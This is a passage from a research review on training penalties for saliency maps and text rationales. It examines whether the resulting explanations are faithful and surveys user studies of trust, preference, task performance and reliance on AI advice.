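Reliability followed a different pattern. The contrastive penalty raised ViT-B's accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual poses and backgrounds, from 36.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet to 39.1%. R2ET, which stabilizes the order of the features, lowered it instead, to 32.2%, and reduced accuracy on ImageNet itself from 82.2% to 77.2%. These figures are provisional because Jiao and colleagues ran these methods as competitors to their own for only two epochs, and their preprint still contains drafting notes.

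Ye and Farnia cite a 2025 method that uses adversarial fine-tuning to improve the maps of CLIP, a vision–language model that matches images with captions. They describe its benefits as robustness and visual quality, which do not establish that the maps are faithful to the model.

This question appears to be untested on large generative language models. The text models that Lei, Bastings, Paranjape, Jain, Chalkidis and their colleagues trained all classify or rate a text, and the penalties act on a selection of words or sentences, not on attributions for generated text. A test could use the definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which requires that the attributions predict the effects of specified changes to the input within a set tolerance, and that the model encountered inputs with such changes during training. The encoder of a rationale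 model meets the second condition for missing words because it trains on partial texts. A language model trained only on complete sentences does not, so deleting words may show how it reacts to incomplete text instead of which words it relied on.

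## How people judge regularized explanations

Removal tests measure how a network responds to altered images, but papers on these training methods also make claims about people, such as that a cleaner map helps users understand or trust a model. Four research groups tested such claims with participants. Each group asked a different question, so the studies measured different things.

### Liking, stated trust, task performance and reliance

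Liking is a preference for one explanation over another. Stated trust is whether people say they trust the model. Task performance is how well people do something with the explanation, such as predicting the model's output. Reliance is how people act on the model's advice, and it is appropriate if they follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

A high score on one measure does not guarantee a high score on another. People may trust a system because it agrees with them, or distrust it and still have to use it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. They warn that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

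Most of those studies let participants decide, showed them the model's advice, and let them decide again. The informative cases are those in which either the person or the model is right at first, but not both. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) scores them with two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches, out of those where the person was wrong and the model right.
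- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person holds out, out of those where the person was right and the model wrong.

Both ratios are 1 for an ideal user. Suppose a doctor is wrong and the model right on 20 scans, and the doctor is right and the model wrong on 10 others. If she switches to the model's answer on 15 of the 20 and keeps her own answer on 4 of the 10, the ratios are 0.75 and 0.4, and 19 of the 30 final answers are correct. If a clearer map makes her more willing to agree with the model, she might switch on 19 of the 20 and keep her own answer on only 1 of the 10. The ratios are then 0.95 and 0.1, and 20 answers are correct. Accuracy rises slightly, but she now accepts 9 of the model's 10 mistakes instead of 6.

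Real users can come close to this. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment without saliency maps. Participants who saw a model's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% when it was wrong.

### Ratings of maps from three networks

Bhusal and colleagues recruited 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each student saw gradient maps for ten Fashion-MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images, with one map per image from each of three networks. The order was random, and the students did not know which network had produced each map. They rated how strongly they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision, and with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification."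 At the end, they saw the three maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

| | Natural training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 ± 0.75 | 2.99 ± 0.93 | 3.33 ± 1.03 |
| Trust | 2.02 ± 0.82 | 3.08 ± 0.90 | 3.14 ± 1.01 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible (%) | 15 | 27 | 58 |

Nearly all of the gain in trust came from adversarial training. Smoothing added 0.06 points to trust and 0.34 to sufficiency. Even the highest trust rating was barely above 3, the neutral midpoint of the scale.

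The students put more trust in the adversarially trained networks, which are about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary test images and so make about twice as many mistakes. That could be reasonable if attackers might alter the images, since these networks hold up much better under attack. But the statement did not mention attacks, so the higher ratings do not show that the extra trust was warranted. Bhusal and colleagues also report only average ratings over all images, without separating correct predictions from incorrect ones, so their results can't show whether trust fell when a network was wrong.

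In their comments, the students called the natural network's maps "too noisy" and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object better. This suggests they were judging the maps by how well they matched the object, but a map that does so is not necessarily faithful to the network.

The differences between natural and adversarial training are large, but the published analysis of variance for sufficiency may have covered only part of the data. It gave F = 200.38 and p = 7.82 × 10⁻⁷², which together imply 280 ratings per network, whereas 65 students rating 20 images each would give 1,300.

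### Choosing the better of two maps

Halliwell and Lecue showed 29 people randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, each with a map from the original VGG-16 network and one from the network trained with their prediction-guided loss. They named the object's true class and asked which map best highlighted the object. Participants could also answer that they couldn't distinguish the maps or that the maps looked the same.

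The researchers then sorted the images into four cases. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM maps, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Case | Prediction | Map | Original network (%) | Prediction-guided loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Accurate | 18 (7–28) | 44 (30–58) |
| 2 | Wrong | Accurate | 16 (6–26) | 16 (6–26) |
| 3 | Correct | Inaccurate | 44 (30–58) | 22 (10–33) |
| 4 | Wrong | Inaccurate | 16 (6–26) | 12 (3–21) |

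With Guided Grad-CAM, the figure for case 1 rose from 16% (6–26) to 50% (36–64), and for case 2 from 10% (2–18) to 18% (7–29). The intervals for case 1 do not overlap in either comparison, so participants tended to prefer the new maps.

In the paper's text, case 2 means a wrong prediction with an accurate map, as in the table above. The caption of the published table defines it as a wrong prediction with an *inaccurate* map, but that is case 4, so the caption is presumably an error. The difference matters because Halliwell and Lecue want few images in case 2, where a convincing map accompanies a wrong prediction. By that standard, the Guided Grad-CAM version did worse than the original network, though the intervals overlap.

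"Accurate" appears to mean only that participants preferred a map to the other network's map. The original network's Grad-CAM maps were accurate for 18 + 16 = 34% of images, and the new network's maps were inaccurate for 22 + 12 = 34%. Likewise, the new network's maps were accurate for 60% of images, and the original network's were inaccurate for 60%. The remaining 6% are probably images for which participants expressed no preference. Even a map that highlighted the object well would therefore count as inaccurate if participants preferred the other one.

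The percentages and intervals are consistent with a sample of 50 images per comparison. If that is the sample size, people preferred the new Grad-CAM map on 22 of the 33 images that the new network classified correctly and 8 of the 14 that it got wrong. Fourteen images are too few for a firm conclusion, but these figures give little sign that people's preference for the map depended on whether the prediction was right.

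It is also unclear what difference participants saw between the new maps and the old ones, since the two were nearly identical by the structural similarity index. Halliwell and Lecue argue that the index misses visible differences. In their example, two maps of a marmot score 99.9 out of 100 but look clearly different, with one highlighting the face and the other highlighting part of the face and body. Alternatively, the display may have exaggerated small differences. If software stretches every map to the full range of colours, the faint maps (0.001, 0.002) and (0.002, 0.001) look like opposites.

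Halliwell and Lecue conclude that their method increases user trust, but they did not measure trust. A participant could prefer one map without trusting either network. The question also included the correct class, so participants did not have to decide whether to believe a prediction. If the network had labelled a wolf as a dog, a participant could still truthfully answer that the map highlighted the wolf well.

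### Using explanations to change a prediction

Plumb and colleagues gave participants a task that a misleading explanation would make harder. The task simplified a common use of explanations, in which someone receives an unfavourable decision and wants to know what to change. Participants had to raise a model's predicted house price into a target range by changing one feature at a time by a fixed amount. After each change, they saw the new prediction and a new explanation.

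Each participant worked with two models side by side, one trained normally and one trained to be easier to fit with local linear explanations. Participants started from the same house with both models, and the researchers randomized which model appeared first. They replaced the features' names with labels such as "Item 7" to stop participants from using what they knew about house prices. The explanation showed how much pressing "+" for each feature was expected to raise the price. In one example with the normal model, pressing "+" lowered the price because the linear explanation fitted the model badly.

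Sixty workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, completed five rounds each. A few rounds took hundreds of steps, probably because participants were clicking at random, so the researchers excluded the six people responsible. The table shows the results for the other 54.

| | Normal training | Fidelity penalty | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps | 11.45 | 8.00 | – |
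| Found the explanations more useful | 11 | 28 | 15 |
| Found that the price changed more as expected | 11 | 26 | 17 |

The fidelity penalty reduced the number of steps by 30% (p = 0.001). Participants' preferences were less decisive (p = 0.012 for usefulness and p = 0.042 for expectations), and just over half found the penalized model's explanations more useful.

Some participants preferred the normal model because it let them reach the target quickly, so their preference was not evidence that its explanations were good. Plumb and colleagues suggest that the model's badly fitting explanations sometimes helped by accident, when the price jumped unexpectedly into the target range.

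The researchers also ran a simple program on the same task. It favoured features whose stated effect was closest to the remaining distance to the target, with some randomness to keep it from looping. The program also needed fewer steps with the penalized model. It had no information except the explanations and could not learn from earlier rounds, so learning does not explain the result.

The result may have another cause, because the penalty changes the model as well as the explanation. A model closer to linear responds more evenly to each change, so its predicted price may be easier to steer even with a poor explanation. To separate the two effects, some participants would have to work with each model without explanations.

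This is still the most direct evidence that a property penalty can make explanations more useful. However, it is about predicting how a model will respond, and participants never had to judge whether a predicted price was right. Plumb and colleagues chose not to ask about trust because earlier work had shown that misleading explanations can manipulate it.

### Guessing the label from a rationale

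Sparsity penalties on selected words are based on the assumption that short rationales are easy to understand. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption by training versions of a model that selected 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of a film review. The loss included terms for target length and continuity.

The researchers took 100 reviews that the model had classified correctly and hid everything except the rationale. Participants guessed whether the full review was positive or negative and rated their confidence. For comparison, other participants saw randomly chosen passages with the same number of words and about the same number of separate pieces. None of the 110 participants saw the same review twice, because they could have pieced it together from several rationales.

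When shown 10% of the text, people guessed correctly 61% of the time from the rationales and 63% of the time from the random passages. With longer excerpts, they guessed more accurately from the rationales than from the random passages. The table gives F1 scores for each class.

| Text shown | Negative, rationale | Negative, random | Positive, rationale | Positive, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
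| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Longer rationales served readers better, but the benefit levelled off at about 40% of the text. Earlier studies on the same dataset had usually kept 10% to 30%. Shen and colleagues point out that a model may need only one positive-sounding adjective to predict the right label, even when that adjective does not express the reviewer's opinion. A reader who sees only the adjective can't tell whether it does.

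At 10%, the two-point gap between rationales and random text could easily be chance, since each condition had roughly 580 guesses, so it does not show that rationales are worse. The paper's significance test (p = 0.02) does not settle this, because it compares how often people answered "positive" or "negative", not how often they were right. The model had classified every review correctly, so the experiment could not test whether readers would notice a mistake.

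### Studies of reliance on saliency maps

None of these four studies measured appropriate reliance. The larger literature on how saliency maps affect people's decisions is almost entirely about ordinary models. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Of the 47 that included a condition without explanations, 26 found a benefit on at least one comparison, 14 found a harm and 33 found no effect. The counts overlap because a study could report several outcomes.

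Maps usually helped people judge the model (for example, by predicting its output) only when it was wrong, and usually helped people classify images themselves only when it was right. Maps would have this second effect if they simply made people more likely to agree with the model, and some of the studies did find that maps increased agreement with wrong predictions.

Müller also found that the attribution method and map quality had surprisingly little influence on how well people performed. This is a reason to doubt that smoother or sparser maps would change people's decisions much, although the review did not examine training penalties. Scores from automated tests usually did not match how well people performed with the maps, and maps that raised stated trust did not always improve decisions.

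An explanation map can be worse than no map. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned to predict a classifier's decisions. Those who saw maps of whatever was visually conspicuous in the image, computed without the classifier, did worse than those who saw no map. A penalty that made maps tidier but less faithful to the model could have the same effect.

Recent studies using text and tables are no more encouraging. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that wrong AI suggestions led people to wrong answers whether the suggestions came as labels alone, with written reasoning or with highlighted passages. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarizes two earlier experiments in which only explanations that showed similar examples improved decisions. In one, on tabular data, people did worse with saliency explanations than in the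 control condition. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that adding an explanation to a prediction in a reasoning task made people more confident but no more accurate.

People did better when warned about poor explanations. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) showed users scores for the quality of a vision–language model's explanations alongside the explanations. On one dataset, the best version raised users' accuracy by 11.1% and reduced over-reliance by 15.4%. Such scores vary from case to case, so they can help people tell right predictions from wrong ones, whereas most property penalties treat both alike.

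Measuring appropriate reliance also requires knowing which predictions are right, which can be difficult in medicine. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), a study of 51 annotators, the rate of appropriate reliance was 50.9% or 66.4%, depending on the reference labels. When judged against an independent standard, the classifier made no false-positive errors on the test images, so the study could not show whether annotators would have accepted such an error.

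No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured reliance on saliency maps from models trained with property penalties. Other recent user studies varied the explanation rather than the training. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 people maps from several attribution methods, with and without a correction, and *ConEx* (2026) asked 58 people to match highlighted parts of images to concepts. Bhusal and colleagues varied the training, but they used adversarial training and a smoothing block instead of a penalty on attributions, and they measured ratings, not reliance.

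A direct test would need two equally accurate networks, one trained with a penalty and one without. Participants would decide on each image before and after seeing a network's prediction, some with a map and some without. The set would need to include enough images that each network gets wrong. The penalty would have improved reliance if people switched to the network's answer more often when it was right, but no more often when it was wrong.
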